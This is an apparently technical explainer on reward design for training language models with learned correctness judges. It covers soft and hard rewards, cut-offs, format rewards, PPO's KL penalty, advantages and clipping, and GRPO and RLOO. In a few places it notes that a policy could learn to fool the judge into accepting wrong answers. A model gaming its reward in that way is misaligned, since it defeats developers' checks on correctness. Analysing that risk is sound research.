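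These results compare error rates rather than individual errors. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If only 20% of answers are correct, one percentage point of false acceptances involves four times as many answers as one point of false rejections. A single false acceptance could therefore do less damage than a single false rejection, even if a percentage point of false acceptances does more.

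The cut-off that maximises J accounts for this. For a calibrated judge, it equals q, the share of the policy's answers that are correct. Accepting one more answer with score p raises the share of correct answers accepted in proportion to p/q, and the share of wrong answers accepted in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − q). J rises when the first increase is larger, which simplifies to p > q. A cut-off of 0.4 therefore suits a policy that gets 40% of its training questions right, but is too lenient once the policy reaches 70%.

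A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for differences between prompts. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that trains a model with 8 billion parameters to follow instructions in Russian. Rules check whether a response meets a constraint, and a reward model scores its general quality. The reward falls if a response passes the rules but its quality score is below a cut-off. An earlier version of the method used one fixed cut-off, but the best results in the paper came from a separate cut-off for each prompt, equal to the average score of eight responses to that prompt from a much larger model. This shows that varying the cut-off is practical, but the scores measure quality and are not probabilities of correctness, so the result doesn't show that a correctness judge would benefit.

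Researchers also disagree about which error to avoid. According to Gupta and Joshi, one group recommends prioritising precision and another recommends maximising J. The case for precision is stronger if the policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that a judge accepts, because the harm from a false acceptance then grows during training, whereas the calculation above assumes it is fixed.

### Why a soft reward keeps the average and a cut-off changes it

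Suppose the program samples a verdict v for an answer that the judge scores p. Its average value is

E[v] = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

The soft reward therefore equals the average of the sampled verdicts. If a program sampled the judge's verdict on "paracetamol" many times, about 40% of the verdicts would be 1, so their average would approach 0.40. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, where the update for each answer is proportional to its reward, the soft and sampled rewards change the policy in the same direction on average.

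A single sampled verdict has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for "paracetamol", and averaging n verdicts would reduce it to 0.24/n. The soft reward removes this noise completely. With a classifier judge it needs no extra computation, since the program has to compute p anyway. With a judge that reasons first, p isn't available this easily, because the score after one sampled text is usually near 0 or 1.

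If the judge is calibrated, the average of p over the policy's answers equals the share that are correct, so maximising the soft reward also maximises accuracy. With a cut-off, maximising the reward can lower accuracy. Suppose there are two methods of answering a set of questions. With the first, every answer scores 0.45. With the second, half of the answers score 0.95 and half score 0.30. The average soft reward matches the accuracy, which is 45% for the first method and 62.5% for the second. Under a cut-off of 0.4, however, the first method earns an average reward of 1 and the second earns only 0.5, so training would move the policy towards the less accurate method.

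The cost calculation shows that a well-chosen cut-off minimizes the cost of the verdicts for a fixed set of answers. In training, however, the policy changes its answers in response to the reward, and a cut-off does not reward it for raising a score from 0.45 to 0.95.

A soft reward has the opposite drawback, because it keeps rising with the judge's score even when the answer is already correct. Moving from an answer that scores 0.88 to one that scores 0.97 increases the policy's reward by 0.09, even if both are right and differ only in wording. If the judge gives higher scores to certain phrases, a soft reward will train the policy to use them, while a hard reward will be the same for both answers.

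A developer could also use log p or the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), as the reward, but none of the systems above does. Neither is an average of verdicts, and both fall without limit as p approaches 0. Under log p, raising a score from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.50 to 1.00, so the reward would depend heavily on small score differences between answers that are almost certainly wrong.

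The same averaging argument applies to methods with no judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, VeriFree has the policy write its reasoning, then uses the probability the policy gives to the reference answer as the reward. When there is only one correct answer, this equals the average reward from sampling an answer and checking for an exact match. Like exact matching, the method can give too little reward to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "acetaminophen", a policy that is about to write "paracetamol" gets very little reward. Adding equivalent reference answers helped only slightly.

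*RLPR* (2025), a related method, deliberately gives up the equivalence. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so one unlikely token can dominate it. *RLPR* gives the example of a three-token reference answer with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, compared with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference caused by a small change in the first token's probability, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. RLPR uses the mean as the reward, which is steadier but is no longer the probability of the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that, for general questions, the scores still rank a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a judge and 61% for rules.

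### Soft against hard rewards in training

If soft rewards only remove noise, they should help most where the judge is often unsure. Su and colleagues tested soft rewards on two kinds of question with three training methods, using RM-7B and its 72-billion-parameter teacher as judges. REINFORCE, the basic method, weights each answer's update by its reward. RLOO, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. The table gives the accuracy of the policy trained from Qwen2.5-7B.

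| Method and judge | Exam questions, hard | Exam questions, soft | School mathematics, hard | School mathematics, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B judge | 26.6% | 30.3% | 62.7% | 62.3% |
| REINFORCE, RM-7B | 27.3% | 31.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 72B judge | 28.4% | 30.6% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| RLOO, RM-7B | 28.1% | 30.0% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| GRPO, 72B judge | 25.5% | 27.0% | 63.9% | 63.3% |
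| GRPO, RM-7B | 25.0% | 30.3% | 64.8% | 64.0% |

(The mathematics runs used a variant called REINFORCE++ in place of REINFORCE.)

On exam questions from many subjects, the soft reward did better in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 points according to the paper's table (its text says 2.2 to 5.0). On mathematics, it did slightly worse in five of the six. The mathematics test has 9,000 questions, so differences of less than a point could easily be chance. The exam test has 6,000, and the random choice of questions would typically shift a difference by about 0.8 points. The larger gains are well above that, but with only one result per setting, we can't tell how much scores would vary if training were repeated.

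RM-7B's scores during mathematics training help explain the lack of a gain there. Of the 3,000 scores, 2,215 were below 0.1, 519 were at least 0.9, and only 266 (about 9%) were in between. If each of those 266 is taken at the middle of its range, sampling from them would produce the less likely verdict in only about 2% of all 3,000 cases, so a soft reward had little noise to remove.

Other experiments suggest that so little noise does no visible harm. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO and reversed some of the checker's verdicts. Flipping each verdict with probability ε makes the average reward (1 − 2ε) times the true reward, plus ε. This shrinks and shifts the average reward without changing which answers earn more on average. GRPO's normalisation cancels most of the shrinking and all of the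 shift, leaving mainly the added noise. Training with accurate verdicts raised the model's accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs kept 91% and 106% of that gain. With 30% flipped, the runs kept 61% and 83%, measured earlier in training and on a different set of questions.

Random noise can do more harm than this. In a code-generation study led by Plesner, which Gupta and Joshi also review, flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. That loss is closer in size to Su and colleagues' gains on exam questions. But Su and colleagues don't publish the judge's scores on those questions, so it isn't clear whether sampling produced that much noise.

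Another possible cause is the number of questions that give no signal. The policy started with 15% accuracy on exam questions and 43% on mathematics. Su and colleagues sampled four answers per question for RLOO and eight for GRPO. If every question were equally hard, four answers would all be wrong 52% of the time on the exam questions and about 10% of the time on mathematics, and eight answers would all be wrong 27% and 1% of the time. When every answer to a question gets a hard reward of 0, RLOO and GRPO get no signal from that question. Soft rewards still differ a little, and GRPO magnifies small differences because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. The two rewards therefore no longer give exactly the same average update under GRPO. This might explain the 5.3-point gain with RM-7B, but it can't be the only cause, because the gain with the 72B judge under GRPO was the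 smallest of the six.

Su and colleagues also trained two other policies with RLOO. On exam questions, soft rewards again did better than hard ones in every case, by 0.8 to 4.8 points. On mathematics, they made almost no difference, except when RM-7B judged DeepSeek-Math-7B, which reached 40.6% with soft rewards but only 23.1% with hard ones. Soft rewards evidently limited the damage from an unreliable judge, but the policy still scored well below the 49.3% it reached with a rule-based checker.

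These comparisons have two weaknesses. RM-7B's teacher also graded the test answers, so a policy that learned to exploit the teacher's mistakes would also score higher on the test. None of the three training methods is PPO, although the argument about averages doesn't depend on the method unless the program normalises or clips the rewards.

Gupta and Joshi report another case where graded scores beat hard decisions, in training that used the majority answer among several samples as the label instead of a reference answer. Weighting the votes by a checking tool's scores improved training in all 15 combinations of model and test, even though the tool's precision was only 25% to 39%. Using the same tool as a hard filter made training worse. Because the scores weighted votes rather than serving directly as rewards, this result supports the general idea of graded scores more than the particular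 formula.

A soft reward needs scores that reflect whether answers are correct. When Su and colleagues took p from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model that gave correct answers very low probabilities, the policy trained with REINFORCE ended at 10.9%, below where it had started.

### Rewards for partly correct answers

The soft reward of 0.40 for "Paracetamol" reflects only the judge's uncertainty, since the answer is completely correct. Some tasks do allow partial success, and a graded reward can give credit for it.

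*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks an instruction into a checklist of K requirements and sets the reward to the share that the judge considers met. In the paper's example, the response must have three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", so meeting two of these requirements gives a reward of 2/3. Because the judge reasons before each verdict, the program samples several verdicts per requirement and counts the requirement as met if the share of "yes" verdicts reaches a cut-off. For a generative judge, this corresponds to accepting p above t.

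Averaging over a checklist of K requirements reduces noise, as averaging over verdicts does. If the judge's errors on different requirements are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K). Unlike the soft reward for a single answer, partial credit changes the training objective, because a response that fails one requirement has failed the task but still receives most of the reward.

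Dash and colleagues work out when the exchange is worthwhile. They measure how far each reward moves the update from the one that perfect pass-or-fail verdicts would give. For a response that fails the task, the checklist is guaranteed to be at least as good as a single overall verdict if

(average checklist reward)² + 1/(4K) ≤ chance that the single verdict is a false acceptance

If a judge checks three requirements and is right about each one 90% of the time, a response that meets two of them earns an average of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or 0.63, and the left side of the inequality is 0.48. The guarantee therefore holds only if a single overall verdict would wrongly accept such a response at least 48% of the time. For a response that meets none of the requirements, the threshold is only 9%, so partial credit does the most harm with near misses. It can still help in practice. Checklist rewards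 raised scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test that can be graded with rules, by up to 11.1 points.

Short factual answers usually can't be broken down into parts, since a response either names the right drug or doesn't. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison argue that 0-or-1 verdicts are brittle because they give too little credit to partly correct and alternative answers. Their method, HERO, therefore combines a checker's verdict with a reward model's continuous score, which it keeps within bounds. As with any preference score, the extra detail may measure style instead of correctness.

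### What format conditions pay for

HuatuoGPT-o1's middle value of 0.1 looks like partial credit for a wrong answer, but it is really a payment for reasoning first. If f is the share of responses that reason before answering, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts, the average reward is

f · (0.1 + 0.9a)

A policy can earn 0.1 for reasoning even on a question it never gets right, so training can still reinforce the reasoning. Under ControlMed's rule, wrong answers earn 0 with or without reasoning, so the format condition affects training only on questions the policy sometimes gets right.

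Both rules give zero reward to "Tylenol" without reasoning, although the answer is correct. HuatuoGPT-o1's rule gives a higher reward to a wrong answer with reasoning. This makes sense if the developer wants a model that always explains its answers, or expects reasoning to raise accuracy later. But the reward then no longer measures correctness alone, so a policy's average reward can rise without more of its answers being correct.

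Hou's experiments show that a format condition achieves little by itself. In two runs, the reward depended only on whether a response had the required form. The policy learned to produce that form in 97% of its responses, but its accuracy rose from 18.3% to only 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other. These gains were 30% and 16% of the gain from accurate verdicts. It therefore matters that HuatuoGPT-o1's reward for format is only 0.1, one ninth of the extra 0.9 that a policy earns when the judge accepts its answer.

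Su and colleagues don't use format rewards. A learned judge can do without the fixed format that rule-based checkers need to find the final answer. They also cite evidence that strict format rewards can hinder exploration, especially when training starts from a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. However, their judge reads only the last line, so their reward still includes a mild format condition.

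### Asking the judge only about rejected answers

The hybrid checker accepts any answer that either the rules or the judge accept, including the wrong answers that either accepts. This works well because the rules wrongly accept so few answers. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the hybrid accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, with precision still above 98%. It also did better than small judges alone.

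Overall precision can be high even when a sizable share of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are correct, and that the rules accept 43 of those and no wrong ones. The judge scores the other 57 answers, of which only 7 are correct. If it accepts 6 of the 7 and 2% of the 50 wrong answers, it adds six correct answers and one wrong one. Overall precision is then 49 out of 50, or 98%, but one in seven of the answers the judge accepted is wrong.

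The rules save computation, since the judge reads 57 answers instead of 100. They don't protect against a policy that learns to fool the judge, because every wrong answer that fails the rules still goes to the judge. If the policy learned to make the judge accept half of its wrong answers, the hybrid would reward 25 wrong answers in this batch, as many as the judge alone would.

For their main training runs, Huang and colleagues combined the Hugging Face checker with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specifically trained as a judge. TinyV, another system that Gupta and Joshi review, has the same design and a judge of similar size (1.5 billion parameters). TinyV added 6% to the time of each training step, compared with 25.7% for Huang and colleagues' hybrid. The TinyV paper doesn't report how often the judge accepts wrong answers, which is the error that the rules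 can't catch because they run before the judge.

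## How does PPO use one reward per answer to change the model?

Whichever rule sets it, the reward is a single number for an answer that may be hundreds of tokens long. Before PPO can update the model's weights, it has to use that number to determine whether to make each token more or less likely, and by how much. Most of the algorithm deals with the size of these changes.

In one response to the question about the pain and fever drug, the policy writes some reasoning and finishes with four tokens: "Answer", a colon, "paracetamol" and an end marker. (A real model would probably split the drug's name into several tokens.) Suppose that, when choosing the name, the policy gives "acetaminophen" a probability of 0.3, "paracetamol" 0.3 and "ibuprofen" 0.4. The judge accepts the first two, for a reward of 1, and rejects the third, for a reward of 0, so the expected reward is 0.6.

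### A reward for every token

PPO treats each token as an action that the policy chooses based on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The judge scores only complete answers, so the training program assigns its reward to the last token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of methods for training on human preferences, describes this arrangement, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it the usual one.

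Every token also carries a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. If R is the judge's reward, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty, the reward for token t is

r_t = −β · log(π(y_t) / π₀(y_t)), plus R if t is the last token

Here π(y_t) is the probability the policy gave the token when it wrote the answer. If the starting model gave "paracetamol" a probability of 0.15 and the policy now gives it 0.30, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69. With β = 0.03, the penalty is about 0.02. A token that is less likely than under the starting model gets a small increase in reward instead, but averaged over the policy's own answers, the sum of the logarithms is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

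The token penalties add up over a long answer. With β at 0.03, if the logarithms for all the answer's tokens sum to 10, the total penalty is 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for being right. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, changing the policy can raise the average reward by at most 1. If the average divergence exceeds 1/β, or about 33, the penalty outweighs any possible gain, and the policy does worse on this objective than if it hadn't changed.

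Preference scores have no such ceiling. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on training models to summarise posts. (This is a different Huang from the one who tested rule-based checkers.) Two of their smallest models reached divergences of about 50 and 85 with β at 0.05, which subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards. The reward model's scores more than offset these penalties, although the resulting summaries were poor. A judge's probability could not have offset them because it cannot exceed 1.

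The effect of the KL penalty also depends on where the program applies it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. Adding the same log-ratio directly to the training loss adds noise but no effective KL penalty, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. When the log-ratio is in the reward, it multiplies that gradient, so the penalty doesn't average out.

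For HuatuoGPT-o1, Chen and colleagues included the KL penalty in the reward. One formula in their paper adds the KL term, which would reward the policy for drifting, but they must have intended to subtract it, as their algorithm listing does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers now turn the penalty off.

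### What the value model expects

A reward of 1 is more informative on a question that the policy nearly always gets wrong than on one it nearly always gets right. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will eventually receive.

The value model predicts the reward at each position from the prompt and the tokens so far. Its input normally excludes the reference answer. It learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that followed. If 60% of answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.6. So the prediction estimates how often the judge will accept the answer, whether or not the judge is right.

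Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues start the value model as a copy of the reward model, which already takes a prompt and a response as input. This works less well with a correctness judge, because the judge was trained to compare a response with a reference answer that the value model won't have. The value model can also start as a copy of the policy with a new output layer.

The value model is usually about as large as the policy. PPO may therefore need four models in memory at once: the policy, the starting model for the KL penalty, the value model and the judge.

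### From predictions to advantages

The advantage measures how much better or worse an outcome was than expected. In the simplest version, the program subtracts the expected reward from the final reward. If the expected reward is 0.6 and there is no discounting or KL penalty, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and a rejected one has 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Rejection brings the larger push here because it is less expected.

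This version gives the same credit to every token written while the prediction was 0.6, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a way to use the predictions to divide the credit more finely. They tested it on simulated robots that learned to walk and stand up, and PPO adopted it. Let V(s_t) be the prediction just before token t, with V = 0 once the answer has ended. The surprise at each token is

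δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and the advantage is a sum of the surprises from that token onwards, with later ones counting for less:

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

Suppose the prediction stays at 0.6 through the reasoning and rises to 0.9 after the policy writes "paracetamol". The surprise is 0.3 at the drug's name and 0.1 at the end marker, where the reward of 1 arrives. With γ = 1 and no KL penalty, the advantages depend on λ as follows.

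| Token | Prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.4 |
| Colon | 0.6 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| "paracetamol" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.395 | 0.4 |
| End marker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With λ = 0, each token gets credit only for the change in the prediction that it caused. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and every token gets the final reward minus the prediction at its own position. Setting λ = 1 is noisier, because a token's advantage depends on everything that comes after it. But errors in the value model then don't bias the average gradient, because a baseline that depends only on the earlier text cancels out of it. With λ below 1, these errors can systematically push the policy the wrong way. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider this bias worse than noise, since more data can't remove it.

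The other parameter, γ, discounts rewards that arrive later, which is a reasonable way to limit noise in a game that lasts for hours. But in a 500-token answer, a γ of 0.99 would shrink the reward credited to the first token to less than 1% of its value and make short answers look better than long ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the judge scores the whole response, so there is no principled reason to give earlier tokens less credit, and nearly all implementations for language models set γ to 1.

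Values of λ slightly below 1 can have the same effect. In the example, a reasoning token 100 places before "Answer" has an advantage of 0.4 with λ = 1 but only 0.002 with λ = 0.95. This is acceptable if the value model's prediction rises when good reasoning appears. For example, if it rises from 0.6 to 0.9 when the policy states that N-acetylcysteine treats paracetamol overdose, that step gets the credit. If the prediction doesn't change until the drug's name appears, the reasoning before it gets almost no credit.

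The available evidence favours a high λ. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained models based on Llama-7B using a reward model of human preferences, with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell steadily as λ fell. They argue that a pretrained model considers only a few plausible tokens at each step, so noise is a smaller problem than for a robot that starts with random movements. Their runs don't show how large the difference would be with a correctness judge instead, but the arithmetic suggests that it grows with the length of the reasoning.

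### The probability ratio and the clipped objective

The program now has an advantage for every token and can start changing the weights. For each token it computes the probability ratio

ρ_t = π_new(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answer and π_new is the policy as it stands after any updates on the current batch. This is a different comparison from the one in the KL penalty. The starting model π₀ usually stays fixed throughout training, while π_old changes with each new batch.

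Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the objective to maximise as the average over tokens of

min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" suggests an ε of 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

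At the first update, both policies are the same and every ratio is 1. (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network in training, because it would make the two probabilities differ even with identical weights.) The gradient is then the advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability, as in REINFORCE. With the advantage of 0.4 for "paracetamol", the gradient with respect to that token's logit is 0.4 × (1 − 0.3), or +0.28. For the alternatives' logits, it is −0.12 for "acetaminophen" and −0.16 for "ibuprofen".

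Accepting a single answer thus lowers the probability of another correct answer, only because the policy didn't happen to write it. Averaging over many samples corrects this. With advantages of +0.4 for the two correct names and −0.6 for the wrong one, the average gradient is +0.12 for each correct name and −0.24 for "ibuprofen". PPO needs a reasonably large batch partly so that these chance effects can cancel.

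After the first update, the ratios move away from 1. Suppose the probability of "paracetamol" has risen from 0.30 to 0.39, a ratio of 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. PPO uses the smaller term, 0.48, which stays the same if the ratio changes slightly, so its gradient is zero and this token no longer contributes to the update.

Suppose that "ibuprofen", in a rejected answer, has also reached a ratio of 1.3, going from 0.40 to 0.52. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every answer, and "ibuprofen" may have been right for another question in the batch. The unclipped term is 1.3 × (−0.6) = −0.78 and the clipped term is 1.2 × (−0.6) = −0.72. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down. The table also covers ratios below the clipping range.

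| Ratio | Objective when A = +0.4 | Gradient? | Objective when A = −0.6 | Gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.28 | Yes, upwards | −0.48 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | Yes, upwards | −0.60 | Yes, downwards |
| 1.3 | 0.48 | No | −0.78 | Yes, downwards |

The gradient for a token disappears only if its probability has already moved past the edge of the range in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back, however far it has moved. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic estimate because it ignores changes in the ratio beyond the range that would improve the objective but counts those that make it worse. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further outside the range but does not hold it inside, so it does not guarantee stable training.

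The way the objective is averaged also affects how strongly the reward acts on each token. Many programs average over the tokens of each answer and then over answers, so that every answer counts equally. If two rejected answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens and the same advantage throughout, each token of the longer one is then penalized a tenth as much. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch instead weights every token equally, but gives long answers more total influence.

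### Several passes over one batch

Sampling answers and judging them takes a lot of compute, so PPO uses each batch more than once. A full step goes like this:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program stores the probability of every token.
2. The judge scores the answers, the starting model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the value model makes its predictions.
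3. The program computes the advantages and keeps them fixed.
4. It goes through the batch several times, recomputing the ratios and updating both the policy and the value model.
5. It discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy.

Three passes use each verdict three times, including the wrong ones. If the judge has accepted "aspirin", all three passes can raise that answer's probability, until clipping stops the increase.

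The clip has an effect only after the first update on a batch. If a program makes a single update and then samples new answers, every ratio is exactly 1 and PPO reduces to a policy-gradient method with a value model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one to four updates per batch as common practice.

### What the scale of the reward changes

A reward of 10 for a correct answer is often no stronger an incentive than a reward of 1, because most programs normalise the advantages by subtracting their average over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation.

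Take a batch in which the judge accepts 60% of the answers and the value model predicts 0.6 for all of them. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, the advantages are +0.4 and −0.6, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Normalising turns them into +0.82 and −1.22. If the rewards were 10 and 0, the advantages would be +4 and −6 and the standard deviation 4.9, so the normalised values would be the same. In general, if q is the share of accepted answers, the normalised advantages are

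+√((1 − q) / q) for accepted answers and −√(q / (1 − q)) for rejected ones

The two reward values don't appear in these formulas, so shifting or rescaling a two-valued reward changes nothing once the value model has adjusted. Even without normalisation, the effect of a constant rescaling is largely cancelled in most of these systems, because they use the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

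However, the shift only cancels if it applies once per answer. A constant added to every token's reward doesn't cancel, because a longer answer includes it more times. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested a version of reward normalisation that subtracts the average token reward, divides by the standard deviation and adds the average back. This adds a constant to each token's reward, which may be why their models wrote shorter summaries with it. The summaries also did worse in comparisons.

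The scale still matters relative to the KL penalty. Multiplying the judge's reward by 10 while leaving β alone has the same effect as dividing β by 10. If training continued until the policy could gain nothing more, the best policy under the combined objective would be

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

The odds of one kind of answer over another grow by a factor of e^(d/β) compared with the starting model, where d is the difference in their rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.03, the factor is about e^33, so the penalty hardly limits how far correct answers can replace wrong ones. It mainly discourages changes that earn no reward.

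With smaller rewards of 0.09 and 0, the odds of a correct answer would rise by a factor of only e^3, or about 20. If the starting model answered a question correctly 10% of the time, its odds would go from 1:9 to about 20:9, and even the best policy would be right only 69% of the time. A soft reward can shift the odds between two wordings of a correct answer by the same factor if it scores them 0.97 and 0.88.

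### The 1, 0.1 and 0 scheme

These results help explain HuatuoGPT-o1's rewards, which are 1 for an accepted answer, 0.1 for a rejected one and 0 for a response without reasoning. When every response includes reasoning, only the first two rewards occur. Apart from the effect of the KL penalty, they produce the same normalised advantages as 1 and 0, so giving rejected answers 0.1 instead of 0 makes no difference.

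The reward for including reasoning begins to matter when some responses leave it out. Suppose that of 100 responses, the judge accepts 50 and rejects 40, and 10 have no reasoning. The average reward is 0.54. If the value model predicts this for every response, the normalised advantages are +1.00 for accepted responses, −0.95 for rejected ones and −1.17 for those without reasoning. PPO therefore still pushes strongly against a rejected response despite its positive reward, and pushes only about a fifth harder against one without reasoning.

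The 0.1 reward for a wrong answer with reasoning gives a positive advantage only if the value model predicts a reward below 0.1, which means the policy almost never gets that question right. If the policy always fails but reasons 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.09. Before normalisation, an answer with reasoning then has an advantage of +0.01 and one without reasoning has −0.09, so both push the policy only weakly.

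With Chen and colleagues' KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.03, the gap of 0.9 between accepted and rejected answers raises the odds of the higher-reward response by a factor of e^30 in the best policy, while the gap of 0.1 raises them by e^3.3, or about 28. If the starting model reasoned in half of its responses to a question it could not answer, the best policy would do so in about 97%. If the middle reward were 0.01, the smaller factor would be 1.4 and the share 58%.

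### Published settings

The amount of published detail differs greatly between the two medical systems. The table compares them with the summarisation models of Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, whose paper gives nearly all the details.

| Setting | HuatuoGPT-o1 | ControlMed | Summarisation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | Not given | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | 3 | Not given | 4 |
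| KL coefficient β | 0.03 | Not given | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 128 | 8 | 512 |
| Discount γ | 1 | Not given | 1 |
| λ | Not given | Not given | 0.95 |

In ControlMed, Lee and colleagues give the clipped objective but no value for ε, and their reward formula has no KL term. They report one epoch of reinforcement learning, which probably means one pass through the training questions. HuatuoGPT-o1's three PPO epochs are instead passes over each batch of answers. If ControlMed also made only one update per batch, its clip never took effect.

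HuatuoGPT-o1 and ControlMed use the same learning rate, but HuatuoGPT-o1 uses a batch size of 128 and ControlMed uses 8. If the true acceptance rate is 60%, the share of answers accepted typically varies by about 4 percentage points in a batch of 128 and 17 points in a batch of 8. Each of ControlMed's updates therefore depends much more on which answers the policy happened to sample. A low learning rate limits this effect because the noise can average out over many small updates. The paper doesn't compare batch sizes, so we can't tell whether the smaller batch made ControlMed less accurate.

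HuatuoGPT-o1 does not report its λ, which may matter because the model writes long chains of reasoning. The table of advantages above shows that the choice between 0.95 and 1 can determine whether the final verdict has any effect on the advantages of early steps. Anyone trying to reproduce the result would have to guess the value.

### GRPO and RLOO

Much of the evidence on learned judges comes from two methods that drop the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), gives two reasons for doing without it: the memory and computation it takes, and the difficulty of training accurate predictions at every token when only the last one has a reward. Both methods sample several answers to the same prompt and use their rewards as the baseline. For answer i in a group of K, the advantages are

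RLOO: A_i = R_i − (average reward of the other K − 1 answers)

GRPO: A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If the judge accepts three of four answers, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) gives each accepted answer an advantage of +0.33 and the rejected one −1. GRPO gives them +0.58 and −1.73. Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues, who brought RLOO to language models, argue that this suits the task because only complete answers have a real reward, so the whole answer can be treated as one action. Unlike these two methods, PPO can still learn from a prompt whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, because its baseline comes from the value model.

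GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip, but *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and made only one update per batch, so the clip had no effect. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss and uses a different formula for it, which is never negative for any token. *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that this formula gives a biased gradient in either the reward or the loss. RLOO, like PPO, subtracts the penalty from the reward.

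These differences affect how far results with one method apply to another. GRPO normalises the judge's rewards before the KL penalty is applied, so rewards of 10 and 0 have exactly the same effect as 1 and 0, even relative to the penalty. GRPO also magnifies small differences in format rewards. Suppose that, under HuatuoGPT-o1's reward scheme, all eight answers to a question are wrong and one of them lacks reasoning. PPO, which normalises over the whole batch, would push the seven answers with reasoning up slightly and the one without it down modestly. GRPO would give each of the seven +0.38 and the other −2.65, as large as if seven answers had been right and one wrong. A minor format reward, or a small quirk in a soft score, can therefore have much more influence under GRPO than under PPO.

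## What does PPO's clipping stabilise, and what does it leave unprotected?

PPO clips the probability ratio because it reuses each batch, and after the first update the policy is no longer the one that generated the answers. Clipping helps keep the two policies close enough for the batch to stay useful, but it does nothing about the judge's wrong verdicts in the batch.

### Why an old batch becomes misleading

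Suppose the policy gave "paracetamol" a probability of 0.3 and the judge accepted the answer, for an advantage of +0.4. Without clipping, the token contributes 0.4ρ to the objective, where ρ is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Raising its probability to 1 would more than triple that contribution. A token that started at 0.001 could reach a ratio of 1,000, so one lucky sample of a rare token could dominate the batch. Further passes over the batch would keep raising that token's probability, because the batch contains no new answers that might correct the mistake.

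The advantages also go out of date, because they describe what happened after text that the old policy wrote, and a policy that now reasons differently will rarely produce that text. The ratio at one token doesn't correct for changes at other tokens. If the ratio is 1.01 at every token of a 500-token answer, the new policy is about 145 times as likely as the old one to write the whole answer.

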